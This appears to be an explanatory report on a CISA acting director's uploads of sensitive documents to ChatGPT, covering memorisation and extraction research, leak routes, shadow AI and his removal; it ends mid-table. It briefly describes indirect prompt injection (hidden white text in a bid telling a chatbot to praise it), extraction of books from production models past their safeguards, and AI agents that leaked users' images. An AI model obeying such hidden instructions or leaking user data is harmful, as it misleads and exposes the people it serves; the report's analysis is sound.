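Nobody has publicly reported that anyone outside OpenAI obtained the files. ChatGPT's answers to other people are one of the less likely ways for them to have got out, although the coverage often warned of this possibility. Someone who broke into Gottumukkala's account while the chats were still there could have read much more with much less effort.

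### Two readings of the press warning

TechRepublic warned that OpenAI may use an uploaded file to improve the answers that other people get. But OpenAI designed ChatGPT to search a file only for the user who uploaded it. If a company preparing a bid had asked ChatGPT in July 2025 what CISA planned to pay for some software, the question would not have started a search of Gottumukkala's uploads.

The warning is more accurate about training. If OpenAI trains a model on a file, the model may store some of the text closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. But the model Gottumukkala was using could not have learned from a contract at the moment he attached it. Only a model that OpenAI trained or updated later could have done so, and only if five conditions held:

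1. The account's settings allowed training, as the default settings did.
2. OpenAI selected that chat from the billions it held.
3. The sensitive text survived OpenAI's filtering.
4. The model memorised that text, and not just what contracts generally look like.
5. Somebody got the model to reproduce it, despite any safeguards.

Nobody outside OpenAI can put figures on the middle three. As a made-up example, suppose OpenAI selected one chat in 100, filtered out nothing, and its model memorised the sensitive part of one selected document in 1,000. The chance that the model had memorised the text would be one in 100,000, and someone would still have to extract it.

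### Why repetition matters

Models are too small to store all their training data word for word. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much models can store in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training hundreds of small ones, some on random strings and some on real text. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits for each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of two to four bits per parameter for such estimates.

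At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a real model of that size trained on about 7,000 gigabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, because text compresses well and the largest model they tested had only 1.5 billion parameters. But a model like that must lose the exact wording of most documents it was trained on.

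Capacity limits only the total amount a model can memorise, and repetition has a large influence on which documents it memorises. Each time a passage appears in training, the software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that passage more probable. Later adjustments for other text can erase the effect of a single appearance, but repeated appearances reinforce it. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the link between repetition and extractable text the "most widely corroborated result" in this research.

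In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested this with email addresses and phone numbers. They put each one into the training data of four small models between one and 50 times, then checked whether someone who knew the surrounding text could recover it. In one experiment, which used the same 50 items at every level of repetition, the model reproduced none of them after one appearance, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after 50. Another model reproduced almost no items until they had appeared 20 times.

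Those models had only about 75,000 other training examples, so even a single phone number was a noticeable share of the data. It would matter less in a much larger collection. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens (word fragments). For the same number of copies, models memorised less from the larger set. The finished model had not memorised texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more than usual when they were inserted only in the last quarter.

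A model trained on a contract is most likely to reproduce its standard clauses, because they may appear in thousands of public documents. It is less likely to reproduce a company's confidential price, which may appear in only one document. The price could still appear several times in the training data if Gottumukkala uploaded the same file to several chats, or if ChatGPT repeated the figure in its answers.

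Some research suggests the risk should not be dismissed altogether. Wei and colleagues found that a single copy of a test question could measurably improve a model's score on some tests, and that larger models memorised text after fewer repetitions. In *Position* (2025), Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have overrated the danger from the first stage of training, when a model learns from a vast amount of text. They consider later stages more dangerous, because developers then refine the model on smaller sets that often include users' data and are repeated more often. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can memorise sensitive text that appears only in the inputs, which is where an uploaded contract would be. It is unclear at which stage, if any, OpenAI would have used Gottumukkala's chats.

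### The probability of extraction

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text it memorised. The extraction probability, *q*, is the chance that a given request to a given model produces a particular passage in one attempt. It is usually below 100% because chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, it fails with probability 1 − *q*. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

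Suppose a later model had memorised a sentence with the price in Company A's bid, and *q* was one in 10,000. Both the bid and the probability are invented. A competitor who tried once would almost certainly fail. The chance of failing 10,000 times in a row would be 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so a competitor who tried that many times would have about a 63% chance of seeing the sentence at least once. The table gives the results for three invented values of *q*.

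| Invented value of *q* | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring extraction this way because the usual test can miss memorised text. In that test, the model gives only one answer, always choosing the most likely next token. In one of the paper's examples, the test missed a passage that the model had a 16.2% chance of producing when it chose its words with some randomness. Someone would need about six attempts on average to see that passage, and 17 for a 95% chance of seeing it.

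Other memorised passages are practically impossible to extract. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability of passages from a book in a model's training data with that of passages from a newer book by the same author, which the model could not have memorised. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of success would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts a second.

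Cooper and colleagues also found that a short match is weak evidence of memorisation. They gave another model the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them correctly for ten tokens. It did so for 7.5% of passages in its training data, but also for nearly 2% of passages that were not in the data. A price is even shorter than ten tokens, so if ChatGPT told a competitor that Company A had bid $41 per device, the competitor would not know whether the model had memorised the figure or made a plausible guess. Hayes and colleagues point out that a criminal can check a credit card number by other means, but a competitor usually could not check a rival's bid before the government awarded the contract.

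The value of *q* for Gottumukkala's files is unknown. Nobody has published the text, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a model trained on it or how many copies the training data contained. The value would also depend on the model and the wording of the request. OpenAI could estimate *q* for a given passage if it still had the file and access to the model's internal probabilities. DHS presumably has the documents, but testing passages from them on the public service would mean sending sensitive text to OpenAI again. If the model didn't reproduce a passage, that wouldn't prove it had memorised nothing, since a different request might succeed.

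### What researchers have extracted from deployed models

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2019 and 2021 that language models could reproduce private-looking details from their training data. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted word-for-word training text from an early version of ChatGPT. Companies have since added safeguards, so these results are better evidence that extraction is possible than of how easy it was in 2025.

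*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, soon after the uploads. It measured how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* each model reproduced nearly word for word in its best run.

| Model | Share of the book reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
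| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1, from OpenAI | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers did not use the same settings for every model, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models by safety. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

The researchers showed that safeguards on commercial models can fail, even for long texts. But a famous novel is an unusually easy target because it is reproduced and quoted all over the internet, and the researchers knew what they were looking for and could check the result. A private contract isn't widely available online, and an outsider who had never seen it would have to guess how it began and then decide whether the rest was real.

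### Shared chats on Google

In the summer of 2025, some ChatGPT conversations became public through search engines. ChatGPT let users create a link to share a chat, and for a time it also offered a checkbox that made the shared chat discoverable by search engines such as Google. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) stressed that users had to take both steps. Chats that nobody had shared did not appear in search results through this feature.

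Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's results, according to The Washington Times (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some contained very personal or sensitive information, even though OpenAI had warned users that shared chats could appear there. On 31 July, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company had removed the option to make shared chats searchable. He said it had given people too many chances to share things by accident, and that OpenAI was working to get the chats out of search results. Users may also have received mixed messages, since OpenAI's website had apparently once said that shared links were not designed to appear in public search results, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*.

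CISA says Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, about two weeks before OpenAI removed the option, so his chats could have been exposed this way. But he would have had to create a link to a chat about FOUO documents and then tick the box, and nobody has suggested that he did either. Even with the box unticked, anyone who received a link could have read the conversation, so a link he sent to a colleague could have spread the material without the chat appearing in Google.

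### Stolen accounts and breaches

Someone who signs in to another person's ChatGPT account can read the saved chats, including any answers that summarise or quote a file. Mireshghallah and Li wrote that more than 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details had appeared on criminal markets. Foreign intelligence services would have had good reason to target the acting head of CISA, and could also have tried to steal his password directly. How well he protected the account isn't public. If he opened it with a personal email address, CISA may have been unable to require a second login check, such as a code sent to his phone.

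Attackers may not need a password to get into a ChatGPT account. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI in July 2026 with the help of an Anthropic model. They combined two serious flaws to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026).

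Three months later, OpenAI fixed a flaw that could have given an attacker all of a user's private chats if the user opened a malicious shared conversation. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) reported that the researchers who found it had tested it only on their own accounts. By March 2026, OpenAI had also patched a separate flaw that could have leaked user data, according to the OECD's *Major Security Vulnerabilities in AI Systems ChatGPT and OpenClaw* (2026).

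It is unclear whether any of these flaws existed in the summer of 2025. Flaws that appeared later could have exposed Gottumukkala's chats only if he had left them in his account. Deleting the chats would have protected them from someone who got into the account, but not from someone who got into OpenAI's separate store of preserved data.

A breach of OpenAI's own systems could expose many users at once. Other chatbot companies have had such incidents. Mireshghallah and Li describe an open database at the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 that included chat histories, and a breach at OmniGPT the next month that exposed more than 34 million messages. The known incidents at OpenAI were more limited:

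- In 2023, a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI's staff discussed its technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reported that the company did not believe the hacker had reached customer data.
- In November 2025, an attacker took data from Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed how people used one of OpenAI's websites. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), it included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats or passwords. Most of those affected were software developers, with a limited number of ChatGPT users.
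- In September 2026, OpenAI said its own AI agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT Images* (2026).

The last incident is the most relevant because users' material left OpenAI's control. But it involved a small number of images, and nobody has linked it to Gottumukkala's documents.

### Which routes were likelier

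These judgements are rough, since they depend on account settings and deletion dates that nobody has published.

| Route | What an outsider could get | Likelihood in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or hijacked account | Whole chats, and perhaps the files | Low, but probably the likeliest way for a hostile outsider to get them |
| OpenAI staff or contractors | Whatever they opened for their work | Low, since the company held billions of chats |
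| Breach at OpenAI or a supplier | Possibly whole files | Low, and no known incident fits |
| Legal disclosure | Chats, in the hands of lawyers and their experts | Very low, since the known court-ordered batches mostly or entirely predate the uploads |
| Shared chat in search results | The conversation, open to anyone | Very low, unless he shared it himself |
| Memorisation by a later model | Fragments that are hard to tell from guesses | Very low |

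Memorisation ranks low as a risk because all five conditions must hold, and even then someone would probably recover only a fragment. A single lapse in security could let a thief into the account to read a clear summary of a bid. If OpenAI's staff or contractors saw the material while working, that would cause commercial harm only if one of them used it or passed it on.

No exposure has been reported, which is fairly good evidence that the files were not found through search engines, since journalists were looking through the indexed chats and FOUO documents would have stood out. It is much weaker evidence against theft, because a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's records of the devices and internet connections that used the account would be better evidence of whether theft occurred. A login from an unfamiliar place while the chats were still there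 would give DHS a specific reason to suspect that someone else had read them.

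## Whether this was shadow AI

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval or oversight. The term doesn't fit Gottumukkala well, though journalists and security companies applied it to him within days of Politico's report. CISA says it had approved his use of ChatGPT, and the officials say the agency's sensors flagged his uploads. He probably lacked permission, however, to put FOUO documents into the chatbot.

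### Testing the label

ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* describes shadow AI as the use of tools that security teams have not expressly authorised, so those teams cannot track the documents staff upload. In a typical case, an analyst whose office blocks ChatGPT would photograph a contract with a personal phone and ask the chatbot to summarise it, without the employer's approval or any way for the employer to see it.

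Gottumukkala's use of ChatGPT was almost the opposite of shadow AI. He asked the information office for access, and he seems to have used it where the agency's software could detect it. ITPro still called it shadow AI, in an article that also quoted McCarthy saying Gottumukkala had permission. Bloomberg Law put "shadow AI" in the headline of an item that described his temporary exception.

If the exception covered only public information, it is fair to say the fault was that nobody had approved these uploads. But calling them shadow AI for that reason means requiring approval for the data as well as the tool, which stretches the term a long way. An employee who put a forbidden type of file into DHSChat, the chatbot DHS built for its staff, would then be using shadow AI too.

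The label "shadow AI" would fit better if he used ChatGPT after his exception ended, or if CISA's information office had no power to exempt him from the department's ban.

The choice of label matters because different faults need different remedies.

| What goes wrong | Invented example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a tool that nobody approved | An analyst summarises a contract on a personal phone | A good approved tool, training, limits on downloading files |
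| Someone puts forbidden data into an approved tool | A manager with access to ChatGPT uploads a bid | Written limits on data, and software that blocks such files |
| An employer relaxes a rule because of someone's rank | A director gets access that the office refuses to junior staff with the same need | A decision by someone who does not report to the director |

Gottumukkala's uploads were most likely a case of forbidden data in an approved tool. His rank may also have played a part, but the main evidence for that is one official's remark that he "forced CISA's hand".

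Regulators also distinguish between approving a tool and approving the data entered into it. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned that staff may break data protection law by using a chatbot even when their employer has approved it, according to PPC Land. The authority had received a report that an employee at a doctor's practice entered patients' medical data into a chatbot. The employee had also broken the practice's rules, but the practice's permission would not necessarily have made entering the data lawful.

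### What specialists said about the case

Alastair Paterson is chief executive of Harmonic Security, which sells software for controlling what staff put into AI tools. He told ITPro that the episode was "obviously embarrassing but not without precedent", and cited reports that Pentagon staff had used DeepSeek for days before the department blocked it. He concluded that any organisation is susceptible to shadow AI and that "urgent controls" are needed.

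The Pentagon case is only loosely comparable. Staff there had found DeepSeek, then a new tool, before anyone blocked it, whereas DHS had already blocked ChatGPT and somebody unblocked it for Gottumukkala. Better monitoring might have helped the Pentagon notice DeepSeek sooner, but CISA's monitoring did detect the uploads.

Carl Wearn, who leads threat analysis at the email security company Mimecast, said that once someone puts a contract into a public AI model, "control is lost in seconds", and there is often no clear way to get the data back. This largely applies to CISA, which would have depended on OpenAI to remove every copy. Wearn blamed the growth of shadow AI on pressure to work faster, not on carelessness, and wanted managers to set clear guidelines with their staff. The administration was urging officials to adopt AI, but nobody has reported that Gottumukkala was short of time.

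Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University told KBI Media about a different danger, indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and a chatbot that reads it may follow them. For example, a company could put a line of white text in its bid telling the chatbot to describe the bid as the best. Raicu said that until AI enthusiasts can explain such attacks as well as they explain ordinary prompting, "we will live in a world of increasing risk".

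Raicu's remark shows a gap in the usual advice, which is mostly about what people should keep out of a chatbot. An official who followed that advice perfectly could still be misled by an outside document containing hidden instructions for the chatbot. A closed system such as DHSChat could be vulnerable too, because the instructions are in the file itself. Nobody has suggested that Gottumukkala's files contained any.

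Paterson and Wearn both work for companies that sell security products, and Paterson found a shortage of the controls his company offers. He could still be right, but Raicu, who has nothing comparable to sell, did not call the episode shadow AI in her published remarks.

### Samsung, New South Wales and Eindhoven

Raicu thinks organisations ignore documented failures, and Samsung's in 2023 was the obvious one for CISA to learn from. A government body in Australia and another in the Netherlands had similar failures in 2025, but those became public only after Gottumukkala's uploads.

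Jo (2023) reported in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* that in April 2023 Samsung's chip division found three cases in which engineers had put sensitive company information into ChatGPT for work. The material included internal source code. In a memo reviewed by Bloomberg, Samsung told staff at one of its biggest divisions on 1 May that it was banning such tools. Samsung feared that data on outside companies' servers would be hard to retrieve or delete and that other users might see it, according to Bloomberg's story in The Japan Times (2023).

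Samsung's ban covered company computers, tablets and phones as well as its internal networks. Fortune (2023) reported that employees who broke the rules risked losing their jobs. According to IBTimes UK's *Samsung bans use of AI tools like ChatGPT over security concerns*, the company presented the ban as temporary while it worked to "create a secure environment" for using generative AI. These details come from the leaked memo rather than a public statement by Samsung. The ban came after the uploads, so the engineers had apparently broken rules about company secrets rather than a ban on ChatGPT. In that respect, their case is closer to Gottumukkala's than the term "shadow AI" implies.

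The New South Wales case is much better documented, because the agency published its own account. After severe floods in 2022, the state government set up a programme to buy back homes in the Northern Rivers region, or help rebuild them or raise them above flood level. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary employee of the state's Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet about applicants to ChatGPT. It had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, according to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*.

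The authority had not approved the tool, so this was shadow AI in the strict sense. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reported that the authority at first thought the upload might have exposed up to 3,000 people. Forensic analysts later put the number at 2,031. The data included names, addresses, dates of birth and some sensitive health information. The authority has found no evidence that a third party obtained any of it.

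The authority did not say in its public statement how it had discovered the upload. It disclosed the upload in October, nearly seven months after it happened. The state's recovery minister ordered an expert review, according to Janelle Saffin's *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*. An independent review found weaknesses in governance, training and data security. The authority then limited manual downloads from its main systems, expanded mandatory training and added controls to block staff from uploading personal information to AI tools.

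The Dutch municipality of Eindhoven analysed 30 days of activity, from 23 September to 23 October 2025, and found that staff had uploaded many files containing personal data to public AI websites. The files included youth-care records, internal reports and CVs, according to Lintermans in *Privacy and LLMs*, who drew on the municipality's announcement and a letter to the city council. Lintermans co-founded a company that sells AI training. Westhoeve (2026), a lawyer with no part in that business, also reported the leak in *AI in the Workplace* and attributed it to "ignorance and convenience", not malice.

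Eindhoven reported the leak to the Dutch data protection authority on the last day of the sample. It blocked ChatGPT and similar sites, restricted staff to Microsoft's Copilot inside its own secured environment, tightened monitoring and asked OpenAI to delete the files. Lintermans wrote that the city could not work out how much staff had uploaded before the sample began and so could not inform the affected people individually.

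The Dutch data protection authority had already put Eindhoven under intensified supervision in March 2023, partly because the municipality had reported data breaches late or not at all. That supervision ended in October 2025, the month of the leak report, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Intensified surveillance at Eindhoven municipality terminated* (2025). Eindhoven now reported breaches quickly, but the supervision had not stopped the uploads.

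CISA compares fairly well with these other organizations on detection. If the officials are right, it noticed the uploads within weeks, and senior officials could discuss the specific files with Gottumukkala. Eindhoven had no record of which files were uploaded in the months before its sample. CISA has been much less open than New South Wales or Eindhoven, though the comparison is a little unfair because those two were dealing with personal data, which the law required them to report to a privacy regulator. Nobody has said that Gottumukkala's files contained any. Eindhoven also disclosed that it had asked OpenAI to delete the files, while CISA has not said whether it did the same.

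### How common unapproved use is

In a recent BlackFog survey reported by ITPro, 49% of workers admitted to using AI tools at work without approval, and 69% of top executives were happy to put speed before privacy in many cases. BlackFog is a security company that sells software meant to stop data leaving an organisation, so it benefits from a high figure. ITPro did not give the sample size or explain how BlackFog chose its respondents, so it is hard to tell which workers the 49% represents. The executives' answer also describes their attitude, and someone can favour speed without uploading sensitive documents.

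NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI, but policy is lagging* (2025) reported that 55% of Dutch municipal employees used AI tools at work, without formal guidelines or support, and that 90% of municipalities were worried about data breaches or poor security as a result. The 55% figure measures use without guidelines, which is different from use without permission, because an employer that has never mentioned ChatGPT has neither approved nor forbidden it. The article is tagged "Uniserver", the name of a Dutch cloud company, which suggests that the company was behind the research.

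Both figures are self-reported, and employees have an obvious reason to hide breaking the rules. Eindhoven's method was better in principle, because it was based on files that staff had actually sent. But it covered one city for a month, and it would have missed anything staff did on their own phones.

Official breach statistics don't help much either. Dutch organisations reported 39,407 data breaches in 2025, and cyberattacks caused 2,428 of them, or about 6%, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI vergroot risico’s rond phishing en datalekken* (2026). The rest had other causes, such as someone accidentally putting personal data online. A single report can also cover many uploads, as Eindhoven's did.

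None of these numbers measures how often people do what Gottumukkala reportedly did. If BlackFog had asked him whether he used AI without approval, he could, by CISA's account, have truthfully said no. A survey of what people with approved access put into the tool would be more useful for this case.

### Bans, better tools and exceptions

People who want to prevent such uploads disagree about bans. Lintermans argues that a complete ban rarely works because people find ways around it, and recommends clear guidelines, safe tools and training. Microsoft warns Dutch organisations about uncontrolled "bring your own AI", and recommends a clear policy and a "validated solution" as a first step. Both have a commercial interest in this advice, since Lintermans sells the training and Microsoft sells Copilot. But Samsung and Eindhoven made similar choices to protect their own data, and both combined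 a ban with a safer alternative or a plan for one.

Gottumukkala's case is weak evidence that bans lead people to use AI secretly. He asked for an exception to the ban, which left a record that a secret user would have avoided. DHS employees with less influence may have used chatbots on their phones, where the department's sensors probably could not detect it, but there is no public evidence of how many did.

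His case is a harder test of the advice to provide a good approved tool, because DHS had one. DHSChat could take FOUO documents, and the acting director could probably have got access to it. If he had access and still uploaded the files to ChatGPT, an approved alternative was not enough by itself. If he did not, the advice looks much stronger, because the department had taken away the commercial tools before giving him a replacement.

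An approved tool can also lose its approval, so an employer that promises a safe alternative has to keep checking that it is safe. Amsterdam stopped a trial of Copilot in February 2025 after a Dutch government privacy assessment concluded that organisations could not yet use it legally, according to VNG (2025), the association of Dutch municipalities. The assessors later advised adopting it responsibly, and by that autumn Eindhoven was directing its staff to Copilot.

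Others see the exception itself as the problem. KBI Media summarised the view of unnamed online critics that rules fail when they make exceptions for leaders, and added that other people may follow the leader's example. Public Citizen demanded Gottumukkala's dismissal for a similar reason, believing that leaders should meet at least the standard set for junior staff. The critics also have a good practical point, since the head of an agency is likely to handle more sensitive papers than most employees, and giving that person access to a blocked site therefore carries more risk.

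The exception gave Gottumukkala access to ChatGPT, which was blocked for most employees, but the software that looked for sensitive files evidently kept working. Refusing all exceptions would also shut out people such as malware analysts, who may need the site for testing.

CISA could keep allowing exceptions like this one with less risk if it restricted the data as well as the tool. The New South Wales authority's new controls block personal information from going into AI tools, and CISA could block documents marked FOUO in the same way. Gottumukkala could then have used ChatGPT on published reports, but the software would have stopped the contracting files before they reached OpenAI.

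Such a block would still miss some files. An official senior enough to get a website unblocked might also be able to get the block on marked files lifted, so someone outside that official's chain of command should decide whether to lift it.

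## Whether the uploads cost him the post

DHS moved Gottumukkala out of CISA on 26 February 2026, 30 days after Politico reported the uploads, but its published statements do not give the uploads as a reason. The uploads probably added to the pressure on him, but he was already in trouble over a polygraph test he had reportedly failed and over his treatment of staff. According to officials, the department had also known about the uploads since August and had left him in charge.

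### The response in Congress

Representative Bennie Thompson already doubted Gottumukkala before the ChatGPT story broke, and the uploads confirmed his opinion. On 23 December, Thompson, Himes and Swalwell (2025), three senior House Democrats, told Noem that the polygraph affair raised "serious questions about his fitness to lead CISA". In the statement that Hansen quoted, Thompson also cited the reported polygraph failure and accused Noem and "her minions" of "taking a wrecking ball to DHS's credibility".

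Grassley was harder for the administration to dismiss, because he is a Republican and chairs a Senate committee. In a letter of 5 February, he gave Gottumukkala until 19 February to answer eight questions. Seven concerned the accuracy of Politico's report, the permission, its scope, any guidance Gottumukkala had received, the files, the review and any approach to OpenAI. The eighth was whether Gottumukkala was still using public ChatGPT for official business or planned to.

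CISA could have answered part of that last question from its own press statement, which said he had stopped in mid-July. Releasing the files and the review publicly would have been harder, but officials could have shown both to Grassley's staff in private.

No answer to Grassley's February letter has become public. A senator's letter is a request, and only a subpoena can compel a reply. On 11 June, Grassley (2026) wrote to the new acting director, Nick Andersen, about CISA passwords that a contractor had exposed on the code-sharing site GitHub. He mentioned the February letter but no reply to it. He still wrote of "allegations" that Gottumukkala "may have exposed" sensitive information, which suggests that nobody had confirmed them to him. This is weak evidence that he received no reply, because he also listed several older letters to CISA and other agencies without saying whether anyone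 had answered them.

Gottumukkala testified to a House Appropriations subcommittee on 11 February, six days after Grassley wrote to him. His written testimony, *Oversight Hearing* (Gottumukkala, 2026), covered only what a DHS shutdown would do to CISA, including a plan to keep 888 of its 2,341 employees at work, and did not mention ChatGPT. It is unclear whether any member asked him about it at the hearing.

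Even his critics in the House focused on the polygraph. In a letter of 13 March, five House Democrats asked the inspectors general of DHS and the intelligence community to investigate how officials had handled the polygraph (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw, 2026). All five of their questions concerned the test or the employees who had lost their clearances over it, and none concerned the uploads.

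### The removal and the new job

DHS made Gottumukkala its director of strategic implementation, a headquarters post, and put Andersen in charge of CISA. Gottumukkala also lost his job as CISA's deputy director. The department could have replaced him as acting head and kept him as deputy, so moving him out of the agency indicated that it no longer wanted him in CISA's leadership.

The department's public explanation was entirely complimentary. An unnamed official told Cybersecurity Dive that Gottumukkala had done "a remarkable job in a thankless task", had tackled a "woke, weaponized, and bloated bureaucracy" and had saved money by "wrangling contracts". According to Axios, a senior official described the new job as part of Noem's efforts "to stop waste, fraud and abuse". Departments often praise officials they are moving aside, so the compliments are poor evidence that he left in good standing.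 The contract work the official described might help explain why an acting director was handling contracting documents, though nobody has publicly made that connection.

India-West's *Madhu Gottumukkala Out As Cybersecurity Chief*, which mostly relays a Politico report, noted that the department's website did not list his new post and that his duties were unclear. He appears to have left the post in March 2026, but there is no public explanation.

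His departure may have had more to do with Noem than with ChatGPT. On 5 March, Trump announced that he would replace her with Senator Markwayne Mullin at the end of the month (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Replaces Noem as Homeland Chief After Rocky Tenure*, 2026). FedScoop reported that DHS was also replacing its chief information security officer and that officer's deputy. Gottumukkala owed his position at CISA to Noem and would have had fewer protectors once she left, but linking his departure to hers is a guess.

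### The polygraph and the suspended staff

In the summer of 2025, Gottumukkala reportedly asked to see intelligence that another agency had shared with CISA under a controlled access program. Access required a work-related need and a passed counter-intelligence polygraph. According to Thompson and colleagues, who relied largely on Politico, CISA employees told him that earlier leaders had not sought this access because their jobs did not require it. A senior official refused his first request. He won approval for a second on condition that he pass the polygraph, which he reportedly failed in July.

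On 1 August, DHS suspended the security clearances of the staff involved, accusing them of giving him false information about whether he needed to take the test. Three days later they were on administrative leave. Thompson and colleagues counted six career employees, while Walkinshaw's group counted at least five and a contractor.

DHS acted against these employees in the same few days that, by one official's account, security software flagged the ChatGPT uploads. The department is not known to have acted against Gottumukkala over either matter that summer. If the officials are right about August, its leaders knew about both problems by then and decided he could stay.

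DHS and Gottumukkala both disputed the story, but their quoted statements did not directly contradict it. According to The American Bazaar, DHS spokeswoman Tricia McLaughlin said that he "did not fail a sanctioned polygraph test" and that staff had misled CISA's incoming leadership by arranging an unsanctioned one. Her wording leaves open whether he failed the unsanctioned test. MeriTalk reported that, at the January hearing, Gottumukkala denied he had failed. In the words it quoted, he rejected the "characterization" and declined to discuss results that were going through a DHS process "currently underway", but did not say he had passed.

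Walkinshaw's group later alleged that Gottumukkala had failed two polygraphs. Congressional staff heard this from one of the people on leave, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers seek watchdog probe into former acting CISA chief’s polygraph failures* (2026). This person was in a position to know but also had a grievance. The group also understood that Gottumukkala had directed a newly created unit to investigate the staff instead of referring the matter to an inspector general. If so, he was involved in an inquiry into people who had arranged a polygraph for him.

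In late March, DHS closed that investigation and cleared the staff. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph exam* (2026), citing two unnamed officials, put their number at seven. A DHS spokesperson said only that the investigation had concluded and that the department had handled the matter internally. The outcome badly weakens McLaughlin's earlier account, since DHS had suspended the staff for supposedly misleading Gottumukkala and then found no wrongdoing. But DHS cleared them about a month after it removed him, so that decision cannot explain his removal.

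### Costello, the staff cuts and complaints from both parties

Gottumukkala tried to remove Costello in January but was blocked. Asked about it at the hearing on 21 January, he said personnel decisions "are not made in vacuum" and that leaders made them "at the highest levels". Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, told reporters he didn't know whose decision the move had been but that stopping it was "probably a good thing", according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers probe CISA leader over staffing decisions* (2026).

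Cybersecurity Dive reported that Gottumukkala finally succeeded on 26 February, hours before his own removal. SecurityWeek reported that Costello and the acting head of personnel, Kevin Diana, had to choose between another DHS job and resignation; Costello resigned.

The appointees who had protected Costello in January may have been angry enough to have Gottumukkala removed the same day, or DHS may have planned all three changes together as part of its wider replacement of technology officials. The two disputes are hard to separate because Costello's office had reportedly granted the ChatGPT exception and he had met Gottumukkala about the uploads. But there is no public evidence that Gottumukkala acted against Costello because of the uploads.

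The staff losses were a much bigger matter than any of these personal disputes. Thompson put a chart into the hearing record showing that CISA had shrunk from 3,387 people before Trump's inauguration to 2,389 in mid-December, a loss of 998, or about 29%. Gottumukkala told the committee that attrition had been 7.5% the previous year, which fits the chart only if his figure excluded most of the departures.

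Losses on this scale hurt his reputation with employees and with many in Congress, but they probably weren't why DHS removed him. The cuts were the administration's own policy and had begun before he arrived. Representative Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, complimented him at the hearing for "doing more with less", and DHS praised him for much the same thing when it removed him.

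His management of the agency is a more plausible reason. India-West, relaying Politico, wrote that he had lashed out at career staff, dismissed nearly a dozen employees during a staff shortage and reassigned his own chief of staff for challenging him. He had also reportedly cancelled a $30 million contract that CISA needed to find vulnerable government devices, which upset Trump's appointees as well as career officials. These details need caution because India-West's tone is hostile and it repeats unnamed sources at second hand. But the general complaint also appears in Cybersecurity Dive, where four CISA employees welcomed the change of leadership and one called him "clearly the wrong person" for the job.

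In the week of the removal, CyberScoop reported widespread concern about the state of CISA, including among Republican officials, according to Axios. With Garbarino's remark and Grassley's letter, this meant that Noem could not treat the criticism as coming only from Democrats. Politico reported that she had hesitated to remove him because another failed appointment would reflect badly on her when she was already under pressure over immigration enforcement. If that is right, she removed him partly because keeping him had become more embarrassing than removing him.

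### What the timing can and cannot prove

The removal followed several damaging stories, and the table shows how closely.

| Matter | When it happened | When it became public | Time from then to the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
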